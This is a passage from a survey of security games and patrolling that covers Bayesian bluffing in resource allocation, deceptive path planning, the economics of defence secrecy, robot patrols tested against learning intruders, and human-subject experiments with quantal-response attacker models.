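The solution is a perfect Bayesian Nash equilibrium, in which both sides play best responses at every point they can reach and the attacker updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule.

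The worked example has a 4×4 grid, two assets and a limit of 10 steps. Asset 0 is real with probability 0.2 and Asset 1 with probability 0.8. The defender earns 1 for each unit it puts on the real asset before the attacker arrives anywhere, and loses 25 if the attacker reaches the real asset.

If Asset 0 is real, the defender puts its first unit there with probability 0.71. If Asset 1 is real, the defender bluffs by putting its first unit on Asset 0 with probability 0.16. An attacker that sees the first unit go to Asset 0 therefore raises its belief in that asset from 0.2 to

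$$\frac{0.2\times0.71}{0.2\times0.71+0.8\times0.16}\approx0.53 .$$

This happens in 27% of games. In the rest, the first unit goes to Asset 1 and the belief in Asset 0 drops to about 0.08. The defender can choose the values of these beliefs, but their average across games is always 0.2.

In one line of play that starts with a unit on Asset 0, the defender keeps adding units there whichever asset is real. These additional units reveal nothing more, so the attacker still assigns probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47 to the two assets when it reaches a fork between them. The table gives the defender's payoffs from this line of play.

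| Attacker's choice | Asset 0 is real | Asset 1 is real | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Asset 0 | −19 | 1 | −9.6 |
| Go to Asset 1 | 4 | −25 | −9.6 |

The averages are equal, so the attacker has no reason to prefer either route. The attacker is exactly indifferent only when its belief is 26/49, and the defender chose the odds of its first move to produce that belief.

Over the whole game the defender averages −16.68. If the attacker knew which asset was real, it would go straight there and the defender would average

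$$0.2\times(-19)+0.8\times(-21)=-20.6 .$$

Hiding the real asset therefore improves the defender's result by 3.92, or 19%.

Most of this improvement comes from making the attacker's observations far less useful. A defender that never bluffs gets −16 against an attacker that ignores the allocations and always goes to Asset 1. If the attacker watches, it can identify the real asset from the first unit allocated and lower the defender's result to −20.6. Against the equilibrium policy, an attacker that watches can lower the result only to −16.68. Bluffing thus removes about 85% of what the attacker could have gained from surveillance.

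### Turning the game into a linear program

The defender's best policy depends on the attacker's belief, which in turn depends on the policy. Multiplying the belief by the policy removes this circularity. Let $z^\theta(v)=b(\theta)\,\tau^\theta(v)$ be the probability that $\theta$ is real and the defender allocates to $v$. In the example, $z$ is 0.142 and 0.128 for the two ways the first unit can reach Asset 0, and dividing 0.142 by their sum gives the belief of 0.53.

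For a game with one step, the defender solves

$$\max_{z,\ell}\ \ell\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell\le\sum_{\theta,v}R^\theta(u,v)\,z^\theta(v)\ \text{for every attacker move } u,\qquad \sum_v z^\theta(v)=b(\theta)\ \text{for every } \theta,$$

with every $z^\theta(v)$ at least zero. $R^\theta(u,v)$ is the defender's payoff, and $\ell$ is the average payoff it can guarantee whatever the attacker does. In a longer game, every possible history of moves and allocations gets its own $z$ and $\ell$. The $z$ values after a history must add up to the probability of the allocation that led there, adjusted for any chance in the attacker's movement. The limit on $\ell$ at each history also includes the guaranteed payoffs of the histories that can follow. The dual of this program, a standard companion problem with the same optimal value, gives the attacker's strategy.

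The number of histories grows exponentially with the length of the game. On a grid with four directions and two assets, each step can multiply the number by eight, giving up to 262,144 histories after six steps. The program used by Chen and colleagues grows only in proportion to the length of the deceptive phase, because the adversary in their model never responds to what it sees.

### Maximizing deception or maximizing performance

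*Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* criticizes methods that maximize a separate deception score because they produce "deception for the sake of deception." Its tests compare the equilibrium policy with simple alternatives, such as always allocating to the decoy or choosing at random, but not with exaggeration or ambiguity. Against the equilibrium attacker, the alternatives average between −16.68 and −16.88, so the defender loses little by choosing badly if the attacker does not adapt, but loses much more if the attacker learns that the defender is honest.

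*Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) makes a direct comparison in a version of this game with the roles reversed. An attacker knows which of two goals it must reach, and a defender watches it move and adds a unit to one goal at each step. The attacker wants as few units as possible at its true goal.

For example, suppose a road runs three steps from the start to a junction, and from there goal A is two more steps away and goal B is three. A direct road leads from the start to B in four steps. The defender believes that the true goal is A with probability 0.6. If an attacker heading for B takes the direct road, it reveals its goal at once and meets four units at B. If it goes through the junction, it takes six steps, but the defender sends the first three units to A and only the last three to B. The detour adds two steps but is worth taking because the attacker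 meets one fewer unit. An attacker heading for A gains nothing from deception, so it goes straight there.

In equilibrium, when the attacker takes a step, the defender allocates to the likelier goal with a probability equal to the new progress towards that goal divided by the length of the step. Returning to ground already covered does not count as progress. If the likelier goal is the true one, this rule ensures that its defences are, on average, at least as large as if the defender knew the truth. An attacker heading for that goal can therefore vary its route without being worse off, which helps to disguise attackers heading for the other goal.

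Rostobaya and colleagues tested the strategies on 20×20 grids with up to 40% of the cells blocked, using 200 maps for each obstacle density. Against the equilibrium defender, the equilibrium attack did best, as the theory requires, followed by ambiguity and then exaggeration. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the people who watched the team found exaggeration more misleading than ambiguity. These results are compatible because a defender that expects bluffing discounts an obvious feint more readily than people who expect efficient movement.

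Taking movement at face value did not always hurt the defender. On maps without obstacles, a defender that did so performed as well as the equilibrium defender. In one 10×10 example with obstacles, it put 11 units on the true goal on average, compared with 11.4 in equilibrium.

The need for a Bayesian adversary is also a smaller weakness of the equilibrium approach than it might seem, because the equilibrium policy, as in other zero-sum games, guarantees the defender at least its equilibrium average against any attacker, provided that the starting probabilities are right. On the 4×4 grid, an attacker that moves at random does much worse than one that plays the equilibrium, leaving the defender with −8.32. Deception scores are designed to exploit a predictable attacker and offer no guarantee against a less naive one. A small team facing a capable adversary over a few steps therefore has good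 reason to calculate the equilibrium. For a swarm with many goals, a deception score may be the only method that is feasible to compute.

### Deceiving an adversary that can intervene

A compromise is to keep a simple model of the adversary's beliefs but measure deception by its effect on what the adversary does. Suttle, Milzman and colleagues (2025), in *Value of Information-based Deceptive Path Planning Under Adversarial Interventions*, consider an observer that can block a traveller's route. If $J(i,G)$ is the traveller's cost of reaching goal $G$ after intervention $i$, an observer with beliefs $b$ chooses

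$$i^*=\arg\max_i\sum_G b(G)\,J(i,G).$$

The traveller can choose a route that limits the observer's expected gain from its best intervention, which corresponds to ambiguity. Alternatively, it can lead the observer to choose an intervention that does the traveller little harm on the way to its true goal, which corresponds to exaggeration.

Suppose one obstacle would add 6 steps to the route to goal A, and another would add 4 to the route to B. The observer blocks A if it assigns a probability above 0.4 to A being the true goal. A traveller heading for A therefore only needs to bring that probability just below 0.4. A method that maximizes exaggeration would add steps to lower it further, without changing the observer's choice.

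On one test map, the observer could obstruct the way to only two of the candidate goals, but the older exaggeration method still made detours towards the others. The new methods also tended to produce shorter journeys if the observer intervened during a critical window, when its beliefs and the traveller's costs were both most sensitive to the traveller's position. This window covered steps 1 to 5 on one map and 19 to 30 on the other. Outside it, the older methods sometimes did better. Suttle and colleagues tested only these two maps, each with a single traveller.

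Concealment also conflicts with accurate control. A vehicle that steers steadily towards its goal gives an observer better and better evidence of where it is going. *Quantifying Trade-offs Between Stability and Goal-Obfuscation* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2026) simulates a vehicle that has 75 seconds to reach a goal. The vehicle must stay within a set distance of its planned path while keeping the observer's estimates of its goal, the size of the goal area and its arrival time inaccurate enough. The table shows the average share of the journey during which each of two policies broke each requirement.

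| Priority when the requirements conflict | Estimate too accurate | Too far from path |
|---|---|---|
| Concealment | 7.0% | 5.5% |
| Staying near the path | 8.2% | 0% |

In this simulation, prioritizing concealment increased secrecy only slightly and made the vehicle stray from the path much more often. Loosening the limit on the vehicle's distance from the path makes it easier to satisfy both requirements.

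*Adversarial Decision-Making in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for a team that balances its main task against the evidence its movements give an adversary. The adversary uses sequential hypothesis testing, which updates the balance of evidence with each observation instead of waiting for a fixed number of them. With linear dynamics and quadratic costs, the team's best control comes from a system of differential equations that has exactly one solution.

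### Secrecy and disclosure in defence economics

Economists have studied a related choice for defenders whose resources do not move. In *Secrecy and Deception at Equilibrium, with Applications to Anti-Terrorism Resource Allocation*, Zhuang and Bier (2011) ask whether a defender should tell the truth about its allocation, lie about it or keep it secret. Bier (2005) had found in *Choosing What to Protect* that a defender who does not know the attacker's preferences does better if its allocation is public, because visible defences can influence where the attacker goes.

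The 2011 paper's main result, as summarized by Zhuang and colleagues, is that a defender should disclose its allocation if it has no private information and telling the truth costs no more than secrecy or deception. Secrecy or deception can be strictly better if the attacker is unsure about something besides the allocation, such as what the defender's assets are worth or how well its defences work.

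This seems to conflict with the example of two agents and three targets, in which the team loses 1 if it hides each day's deployment and 2 if it reveals it, even though the adversary knows all the values. The models make different assumptions. In the example, agents protect targets completely, and the team gains by drawing their positions at random. Zhuang and colleagues, like Zhuang and Bier, consider only equilibria without randomization. They also assume that an attack on a site with effective defence $e$ succeeds with probability $1/(1+e)$, so more defence always helps but never makes a site completely safe. The Tullock contest in the previous section has a similar rule, and there too a team can show its whole allocation without losing anything. The advice to disclose should therefore not be applied to patrols that depend on being unpredictable.

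A small example shows why private information changes the advice. Suppose half of a defender's sites have defences of strength 1, where attacks succeed with probability 1/2, and half have defences of strength 3, where they succeed with probability 1/4. A successful attack is worth 10 to the attacker, and every attempt costs 4. If the attacker can tell the sites apart, it attacks the weak ones, for an expected profit of 1 per attack. If it cannot, an attack on a random site brings in 3.75 on average, which is less than the cost of 4, so it attacks nothing.

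This protection requires the strong sites to stay silent too. If they prove their strength, the attacker knows that every silent site is weak. When one organisation owns all the sites, it can enforce silence. Separate owners may not cooperate, especially if an attempt costs the attacker only 3, because a random attack is then profitable and each strong site can avoid it by revealing its defences. Zhuang and colleagues find both motives in their model, where some defenders imitate those of less interest to the attacker and others try to distinguish themselves from those of greater interest.

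The allocation can also reveal which sites are weak. Zhuang and colleagues describe a model by Powell in which the defender ignores differences in vulnerability when it divides its resources, so the attacker cannot learn those differences from the allocation. The defender on the 4×4 grid uses the same approach when it adds units to Asset 0 regardless of which asset is real.

How long a deception lasts depends on what the attacker learns afterwards. In the model by Zhuang and colleagues, a defender can benefit from secrecy or deception only once if the attacker discovers each period's true defences at the start of the next, because the attacker then compares what it was told with what it finds. If past defences stay hidden, the benefit can last longer, but even a failed attack gives the attacker evidence, since failure is more likely against a strong site. These findings come from numerical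 examples with two kinds of defender, so they show only that these outcomes are possible.

According to Zhuang and colleagues, the 2011 model still favours disclosure when only the attacker has private information. *On the value of exposure and secrecy of defense system* argues that the attacker's private information can significantly affect the advantage of moving first. It compares disclosure, in which the attacker responds to known defences, with secrecy, in which both sides effectively choose at the same time. A defender that misjudges what the attacker wants may publish an allocation that steers the attack to the wrong place.

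## Simulated and physical robot patrols tested against watching intruders

Most patrol theory deals with one robot on a general map or several robots on a perimeter, and assumes an intruder that calculates its best response. In a simulation, researchers can send a dozen robots around a map of a building and test them against an intruder that starts with no knowledge of the patrol and learns by watching. A successful intrusion reveals a weakness in the patrol, but because the intruder can exploit only the patterns its learning method can detect, a patrol that stops it might still fail against a better intruder.

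### Intruder models

Ward, Bott and colleagues (2025), in *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing*, simulated intruders that each make a single attack. The attack succeeds if no robot visits the chosen location for a fixed time, such as 90 seconds, and the intruder has to finish before a deadline. Every intruder can see all the robots' positions and the idleness of every location from the start. Ward and colleagues have in mind a trusted insider whose presence arouses no suspicion until the attack begins. They compared five models:

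1. The random intruder attacks a random location at a random time.
2. The departure intruder attacks the first location it sees a robot leave, as soon as the robot has gone.
3. The probabilistic intruder, from the group's earlier work, estimates how likely an attack is to succeed in each state of the patrol and waits for a promising state.
4. The learning intruder trains a small neural network while it watches. It can test its predictions without attacking, because it sees afterwards whether a robot would have interrupted it. It watches for at least half the available time, then strikes when it predicts success.
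5. The full-knowledge intruder foresees every move, even random ones, and attacks as soon as an attack would succeed. No real intruder could do this against a random patrol, but its results show how often a patrol leaves any opening at all.

### Four patrol strategies on three maps

In all four patrol strategies, the robots make decisions without a central controller. Under DTAP, they divide up locations by auction. Under ER, each robot chooses its next destination by predicting how long locations will have gone unvisited. Under CBLS, the robots improve their choices through Bayesian learning. Under RAND, each robot picks a neighbouring location at random, excluding any that a teammate has announced as its destination.

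Ward and colleagues ran each strategy on three maps with teams of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 12 robots. They recorded 50 hour-long patrols for each combination, or 3,000 hours in all, and replayed the recordings to the intruders. Each intruder had 300, 1,200 or 3,600 seconds to complete an attack that took 30, 90 or 180 seconds.

On average, the learning intruder succeeded 60% of the time when it had five minutes and 76% when it had an hour. The random intruder succeeded about 53% of the time regardless of the deadline, so learning added about 7 percentage points at the shorter deadline and 24 at the longer one. The probabilistic intruder, which had six hours to learn in earlier tests, did no better overall than the random one.

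The learning intruder's success rate fell from 91% against one robot to 44% against twelve. The random intruder's fell further, from 82% to 25%, so the advantage of learning grew from 9 percentage points to 19. Part of the reason is that a single robot leaves so many openings that learning adds little. Even with twelve robots, the full-knowledge intruder found an opening in 89% of tests, about twice the learning intruder's success rate.

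Longer attacks also helped the defenders. The learning intruder succeeded 88% of the time when an attack took 30 seconds and 49% of the time when it took 180. On these averages, locks or barriers that delay an intruder by two and a half minutes would protect a site almost as well as eleven extra robots.

### Coverage and predictability

The random intruder ignores what it sees, so its success rate measures only how well the robots cover the map. The learning intruder's additional success comes from predicting the patrol.

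The earlier example of one patroller on a triangle shows that a patrol with better coverage can be more vulnerable to an intruder who watches it. If an attack takes two steps, a random intruder succeeds 1/3 of the time against a fixed tour and 4/9 of the time against a patroller that picks each corner at random, so the tour has better coverage. But an intruder who watches first always succeeds against the tour, while still succeeding only 4/9 of the time against the random patroller.

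Ward and colleagues' simulations gave different results. The table shows how often each intruder succeeded, averaged over all maps, team sizes, deadlines and attack durations.

| Patrol strategy | Random | Departure | Learning | Full knowledge | Added by learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTAP (auctions) | 42% | 57% | 64% | 86% | 22 points |
| ER (predicted idleness) | 52% | 42% | 66% | 99% | 14 points |
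| CBLS (Bayesian learning) | 57% | 25% | 71% | 99% | 14 points |
| RAND (random neighbour) | 60% | 25% | 74% | 100% | 14 points |

Learning helped the intruder less against RAND than against DTAP, as one would expect if randomness makes a patrol harder to predict. But RAND's poorer coverage put it at an 18-point disadvantage, and it was 10 points worse than DTAP against the learning intruder.

The evidence that randomness helped is weak. Learning added the same 14 points to the intruder's success rate against ER and CBLS, which do not rely on random choices, as it did against RAND. It also had less room to help against RAND, where the random intruder failed only 40% of the time, compared with 58% against DTAP. The learning intruder failed 38% less often than the random intruder against DTAP, 35% less often against RAND, 33% against CBLS and 29% against ER. By this measure, watching helped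 the intruder about as much against the random patrol as against the others.

An intruder does not need to predict a robot's choices if it can see that every robot is too far away to interrupt an attack. Ward and colleagues attribute RAND's poor results to large areas that went unvisited for long periods with no robots nearby. They conclude that patrols designed to defeat intelligent intruders need to give some weight to efficient coverage, even if that makes them more predictable.

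DTAP had a more specific weakness. The departure intruder, which follows a single timing rule and learns nothing, did 15 points better against DTAP than the random intruder, about two thirds of the gain that learning achieved. Under DTAP, robots do not go straight back to the location they have just left, whereas they often do under some other strategies. Occasional early returns might remove much of this weakness with little loss of coverage, much as robots on a perimeter benefit from turning back now and then, but Ward and colleagues did not test this.

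The results do not refute equilibrium theory, because RAND is not an optimized policy. The theory's Markov-chain patrols use probabilities chosen to control how often, and how irregularly, a robot returns to each location, whereas RAND only randomizes each move. *Random Walks with Traversal Costs* (2026) makes the same distinction. Yang and colleagues' simulations of single patrollers had already shown that a highly random route can leave part of a large map unvisited for a very long time.

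The scoring also favours coverage. An intruder that never attacks gets the same score as one that is caught, so it loses nothing by attacking when its chances are poor. In patrol theory, unpredictability becomes more valuable as the penalty for capture rises. A less predictable patrol might therefore do better than it did in these tests if the intruder would rather give up than risk capture.

### The test with physical rovers

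Ward and colleagues also tested the intruders on data from three wheeled rovers that used RAND to patrol an office. They took 25 windows of 1,200 seconds each from longer runs and replayed them to the same intruder models. The table shows how often three of the intruders succeeded when they had the full 1,200 seconds.

| Attack duration | Random | Departure | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 80% | 100% | 92% |
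| 90 seconds | 72% | 44% | 84% |
| 180 seconds | 56% | 24% | 68% |

With 25 windows, each success adds four percentage points, so the learning intruder beat the random one by three windows at every attack duration. When the intruders had only 300 seconds, its lead was two windows for the shorter attacks and none for the longest. These margins are too small to measure the advantage of learning precisely, and Ward and colleagues caution against strong conclusions. The departure intruder always succeeded with 30-second attacks, probably because a rover could rarely leave a location and return that quickly.

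The rovers used only the random patrol, so the test can't show whether the auction-based patrol would also do better on real machines. Limited battery life prevented the researchers from recording enough hour-long windows. Nobody physically watched the rovers or tried to get past them, and the recorded robots could not react to an attack. The test does show that the learning intruder can use the movements of real robots, not just simulated ones.

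### Random patrols designed with an observer in mind

Adding some randomness to an efficient patrol may achieve little. In *Balancing Unpredictability and Coverage in Adversarial Patrolling Settings*, Basilico and Carpin considered an attacker that watches one location and records the intervals between a single patroller's visits. They designed a patrol in which each location's share of visits is proportional to its value divided by the time an attack there takes.

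The patroller chooses each destination at random and adds a random delay to each journey. It can also leave a location and come straight back, so an attacker who strikes just after it leaves can never be sure of success.

They compared this with a patroller that usually goes to the location with the best combination of value, idleness and short travel time, but sometimes picks a destination at random. The simulated attacker searched its records for the sequence of intervals most similar to the latest ones, and predicted that the next interval would match the one that followed that sequence. It attacked if the predicted interval was long enough.

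Making the second patroller choose its destinations at random more often improved protection only slightly, while the purpose-built patrol did much better. When the second patroller chose every destination at random, its visits were about as hard to predict as the purpose-built patrol's, but it no longer visited valuable locations more often than others. So here too, neglecting coverage limited the benefit of unpredictability.

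Protection was measured as the share of attempted attacks that failed, weighted by value, so a patrol got no credit for attacks that the observer decided not to attempt. Basilico and Carpin also warn that their method may not work against an attacker that can see the patroller's whole route.

In simulations by Patil and colleagues, even an intruder that knew the randomized patrol strategy and had a lot of computing power had difficulty avoiding detection. The intruder's planning problem is a partially observed Markov decision process, in which it must act without knowing the full state of the patrol. Finding the best plan for such a problem is generally intractable, but an intruder may need only a good plan, and the simulations tested only the intruder strategies that the researchers chose.

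An intermediate approach is to plan for an intruder with partial knowledge. Agmon, Sadov and colleagues proposed an algorithm for robots patrolling a perimeter. It aims for a high average chance of detection while keeping that chance as even as possible across segments. Their experiments supported this compromise between a regular patrol and a random one.

### Patrols learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning, which trains a program by rewarding good results, can produce patrols for maps and teams too complicated to solve exactly. Guo, Pan and colleagues (2023) used it in *Balancing Efficiency and Unpredictability in Multi-robot Patrolling* to train several robots to balance those two goals. According to Ward and colleagues, the resulting controllers are highly specific to the map and the size of the team.

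Ward, McConville and Hunt (2024), in *Lightweight Decentralized Neural Network-Based Strategies for Multi-Robot Patrolling*, developed two small neural-network controllers that let each robot decide for itself. Both kept idleness significantly lower than existing strategies did and performed significantly better against a model of an intelligent intruder.

Improving a patrol's coverage can make it easier to predict. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Worst-Case Weighted Latency for Multi-Robot Persistent Monitoring*, train teams to minimize the longest time any location goes unvisited, weighted by its importance. They prove that a repeating schedule can come as close as desired to the best possible result. Their learned patrols outperformed the existing methods they tested, but they did not test the patrols against a watching intruder, who might learn to exploit a repeating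 schedule.

Results across this research are hard to compare. Ward (2026), in *On the Design, Analysis, and Evaluation of Online Strategies*, calls existing comparisons of patrol strategies inconsistent. Wang and colleagues have built a shared platform, M2Bench, for training and testing both learned and hand-designed patrols.

### Training against several kinds of attacker

A patrol trained against one attacker may fail against another. In *Learning Generalizable Patrolling Strategies through Domain Randomization of Attacker Behaviors*, Diaz Alvarenga, Basilico and Carpin trained a single patroller on a map with ten locations. It earned 5 points for each attacker it caught, and the game ended when an attack succeeded. Each attacker waited for a random time, then picked its target by a fixed rule. The table gives average scores for three kinds of patroller.

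| Attacker's target | Trained on this attacker | Trained on all six | Always visits the most neglected location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest unvisited | 198 | 78 | 17 |
| Highest average idleness | 101 | 79 | 4 |
| Longest unvisited in half the map | 394 | 310 | 3 |
| Highest value times idleness | 83 | 312 | 5 |
| Most valuable | 214 | 247 | 0.4 |
| Random, with a strong favourite | 72 | 11 | 1 |

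The patroller trained only on the attacker that strikes the most valuable location scored 214 against it, but no more than 1.5 against any other attacker. A patroller trained on all six attackers averaged 173, compared with 77 for the best patroller trained on a single attacker. Its worst score was also higher, at 11, but it remained weak against an attacker that strongly favoured one location.

The first row shows how a patroller can take advantage of being watched. If an attacker strikes the location that has gone longest without a visit, the patroller can influence where the attack will come. Diaz Alvarenga and colleagues explain that the trained patroller learned to manipulate the time between visits. It scored more than ten times as much as a patroller that always went to the most neglected location.

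This advantage depends on the attacker sticking to its rule. None of the six attackers learns from experience, and the patroller trained on all six faced the same six in testing. The results show that one patrol can handle several known attackers, but not that it can handle a new one.

### When both sides learn

If the attacker and the patroller both learn, training may never converge, because each keeps adapting to the other's behaviour. *Energy as a Concealable State* (Mareddy, 2026) simulates a drone that protects four locations on a grid of 25 and must return to a distant base to recharge. The attacker cannot see the battery level but may be able to infer it from the drone's movements. When an attack begins, an alarm gives the drone the location, and the drone has three time steps to reach it.

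When both sides learned independently, the drone stopped an average of 25% of attacks in the first half of training and 9% in the second. This was partly because its battery was too small. With a battery of 12 units, even a sensible hand-designed patrol stopped no attacks by a worst-case attacker, but with 28 units it stopped 71%. A drone that spends most of its energy travelling to and from its base may need a larger battery more than a less predictable route.

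Mareddy also tried fictitious self-play, in which each side learns to respond to the other's average past behaviour instead of its latest policy. With a battery of 20 units, the drone stopped about 87% of attacks in one preliminary run, but a second run was less stable. With the same battery, the hand-designed patrol stopped only 25% of attacks by a worst-case attacker. The drone may have learned a much better patrol, or the attacker it trained against may have been weak. Finding out would require holding the drone's policy fixed and training a new attacker against it. Mareddy planned this test, along with experiments on whether the attacker can exploit recharging trips and whether the drone can learn to disguise them.

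## Experiments with human players and observers

Most of the theory assumes an adversary that estimates the team's deployment probabilities correctly and best-responds to them. Human attackers may do neither, and in a general-sum game their mistakes can help or hurt the team. Researchers have therefore paid people to play the attacker, to learn what mistakes they make and how a defender should plan for those mistakes.

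### Players who choose a door

Pita, Jain and colleagues (2010), in *Robust solutions to Stackelberg games*, turned the protection of Los Angeles International Airport's eight terminals into a game in which three pirates guard eight doors. The player picks a door and wins treasure if no pirate is there. Each door has its own reward and penalty for each side, all visible to the player and between 1 and 10 points in size. Depending on the game, the player chose after seeing 0, 5 or 20 earlier placements of the pirates, or after seeing the exact coverage probabilities, which stood for unlimited observation.

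The main experiment had 178 engineering students at the University of Southern California, with 40 playing each version of the game. Each student started with $8 and gained or lost 15 cents per point. Later tests brought the total to 218 players and 2,960 games.

The study compared the strong Stackelberg policy with several alternatives. The simplest treats every placement of the pirates as equally likely. Another, called maximin, prepares for whichever door is worst for the defender. A third assumes the player may choose any door within 2.5 points of the best one and plans for the most damaging of these.

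The last kind of policy also allows for anchoring. Psychologists have found that people start by assuming all possibilities are equally likely and are slow to move away from that assumption. If the pirates use a placement with probability $p$ and there are $n$ possible placements, an anchored player believes the probability is

$$p' = \frac{\alpha}{n} + (1-\alpha)\,p .$$

The player reads the policy correctly when $\alpha$ is 0 and ignores it when $\alpha$ is 1. The Bayesian adversary studied by An and colleagues behaves much the same way, with $\alpha = W/(W+k)$ after $W$ imaginary sightings and $k$ real ones. In their standard tests, $\alpha$ is about 0.85 after 10 real sightings.

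A defender can exploit anchoring only if it estimates $\alpha$ correctly. Suppose the team with targets worth 6, 3 and 2 keeps its agents on the first two. An anchored adversary expects to gain $2\alpha$ from the target worth 6 and $2-\tfrac43\alpha$ from the target worth 2. If $\alpha$ is above 0.6, it strikes the guarded target worth 6 and the team loses nothing. If $\alpha$ is below 0.6, it strikes the unguarded target and the team loses 2, twice as much as under the optimal policy.

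The students' choices followed this pattern. When they had seen nothing, the defender did better the more anchoring it assumed. When it assumed full anchoring, it concentrated the pirates on a few attractive doors, and for one set of payoffs its average result rose from −1.46 to 0.7. When the students knew the exact probabilities, these nearly fixed policies did badly because they chose the neglected doors.

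The table shows the results for one set of general-sum payoffs when players knew the probabilities. The last column gives the share of players whose choice was at least as good for the defender as assumed in the policy.

| Policy | Payoff the defender expected | Payoff at the worst door | Players who did as expected or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Stackelberg | 0.39 | −5.00 | 12.5% |
| Allows for near-best choices | −0.36 | −4.58 | 70% |
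| Also allows for some anchoring | −0.30 | −5.00 | 95% |
| Maximin | −1.63 | −1.63 | 100% |

The strong Stackelberg policy averaged −2.19, worse than maximin, while the policy that allowed for both kinds of error averaged −0.33. It is odd that allowing for anchoring helped against players who could see the exact probabilities. Pita and colleagues suggest that people find very evenly spread policies hard to reason about, and so make more mistakes that hurt the defender.

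With another set of payoffs, however, the equilibrium policy was significantly better than all the original alternatives when players knew the probabilities. A later alternative with a different allowance for anchoring averaged −1.35, compared with −1.5 for the equilibrium policy, but the researchers chose it after seeing the first results. They had also picked the three general-sum sets of payoffs so that small departures from the player's best choice would hurt the defender. The experiment therefore shows how badly an equilibrium policy can do against people, but gives little evidence of how often this happens.

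In the fourth set of payoffs, which was zero-sum, the equilibrium policy did best when players had 20 sightings or exact knowledge. With five sightings, a policy that allowed for anchoring was significantly better. This is consistent with the limit Blum and colleagues proved on the gains from tailoring, which is very loose for so few sightings.

### Quantal response

A defender that plans only for doors within 2.5 points of the best neglects the doors beyond that cutoff. In a later experiment, one door offered attackers a reward of 1 and a penalty of 10. Policies with a cutoff guarded it at most about 5% of the time, but roughly 10% of players chose it, and the defender lost 6 points whenever they found it unguarded.

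Quantal response has no cutoff. It assumes that people choose better options more often, but not always. If $U_i$ is the player's expected payoff from target $i$, the player chooses it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_k e^{\lambda U_k}} .$$

The number $\lambda$ measures how reliably the player finds the best option. A player with $\lambda = 0$ chooses at random, and one with a very large $\lambda$ almost always picks the best option.

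Suppose the team keeps one agent on the target worth 6 and tosses a coin to place the other. The adversary's expected gains are 0, 1.5 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.55$, the three targets get weights of $e^0 = 1$, $e^{0.825} \approx 2.28$ and $e^{0.55} \approx 1.73$. The adversary therefore strikes them with probabilities of about 20%, 45% and 35%, even though the first target always has a guard. The team loses 1.03 on average, compared with 1.5 against an adversary that best-responds.

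The next table gives the average loss in the three-target example under four policies. The last policy is the best one against a quantal-response adversary with $\lambda = 0.55$, and covers the targets about 94%, 70% and 36% of the time.

| Policy | Random adversary | Quantal response, $\lambda=0.55$ | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fixed on 6 and 3 | 0.67 | 1.20 | 2 |
| One agent fixed on 6, fair coin for the other | 0.83 | 1.03 | 1.5 |
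| Optimal for full knowledge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuned to quantal response | 0.84 | 0.92 | 1.29 |

Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2013) estimated the value 0.55 in *Improving resource allocation strategies against human adversaries in security games*, which extends a 2011 conference paper. They recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and fitted $\lambda$ to their choices. In the main experiment, new players again chose among eight gates protected by three guards and always saw the coverage probabilities. Each played 40 games, and between 80 and 91 people played each game. Players earned 50 cents plus a cent a point, for an average bonus of $1.45, and did not learn their results until the end.

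The experiment compared ten policies on seven sets of payoffs. The three based on quantal response significantly beat maximin on all seven sets, the strong Stackelberg policy on six, and the earlier policy with a cutoff and anchoring on five. About two thirds of players did not choose the target with the highest expected payoff. Quantal response ranks the targets in the same order as perfect rationality, so it was no better at predicting a player's single most likely choice, but it was better at predicting how the choices would spread over the other targets.

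Yang and colleagues also tried prospect theory, in which people judging risky options give too much weight to small chances and too little to large ones. With the usual settings, they treat a 10% chance as if it were 18% and a 90% chance as if it were 74%. Policies that assumed players would always pick the best target according to this theory did worse than those based on quantal response. Allowing for random error seems to have mattered more than describing the distortion accurately.

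The researchers also noticed that players tended to choose the target with the least cover. They added this tendency to the model and tested it with 80 players on four sets of payoffs. The defender did significantly better on the two sets in which losing the least-covered target carried a large penalty. More than 10% of players had chosen that target under the standard quantal-response policies, and none did once the defender gave it more cover.

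### Simple rules of thumb and trained players

*A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, by Pita, John and colleagues, presents MATCH, a rival method that does not predict the attacker's choice. MATCH limits the defender's loss from an attacker's mistake to a fixed multiple of the attacker's own loss from that mistake. In tests on more than 100 sets of payoffs, it significantly outperformed quantal response. This result raised the question of whether modelling human error was worthwhile.

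Nguyen, Yang and colleagues (2013), in *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games*, answered by changing what the model assumes people care about. Instead of calculating expected payoffs, their players add up a target's visible features. If $x_i$ is the coverage probability, $R_i$ the player's reward and $P_i$ the penalty (a negative number), the attraction of target $i$ is

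$$w_1 x_i + w_2 R_i + w_3 P_i ,$$

which takes the place of $\lambda U_i$ in the choice formula. They fitted the weights to 33 people's choices in ten games and got −9.85, 0.37 and 0.15. An extra 10 percentage points of cover multiplies the odds of an attack on a target by $e^{-0.985}$, or about 0.37. The reward would have to rise by about 2.7 points to make up for this. The new model's predictions passed a statistical test of fit on 51 of 100 other sets of payoffs, compared with 8 for ordinary quantal response.

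They then compared a policy based on this model with MATCH on 22 sets of payoffs. The study had 547 players, including 27 current or former members of an elite Israeli military intelligence unit, and 11,102 games. The table shows the number of sets on which one policy was significantly better than the other.

| Players and game | New model better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
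| Online workers, 8 targets | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 targets | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 targets, new weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

Much of the improvement came from the new description of what people care about, which a robust method can also use. When Nguyen and colleagues added it to MATCH and tuned the limit on losses, the quantal-response policy did better on only five sets and worse on three.

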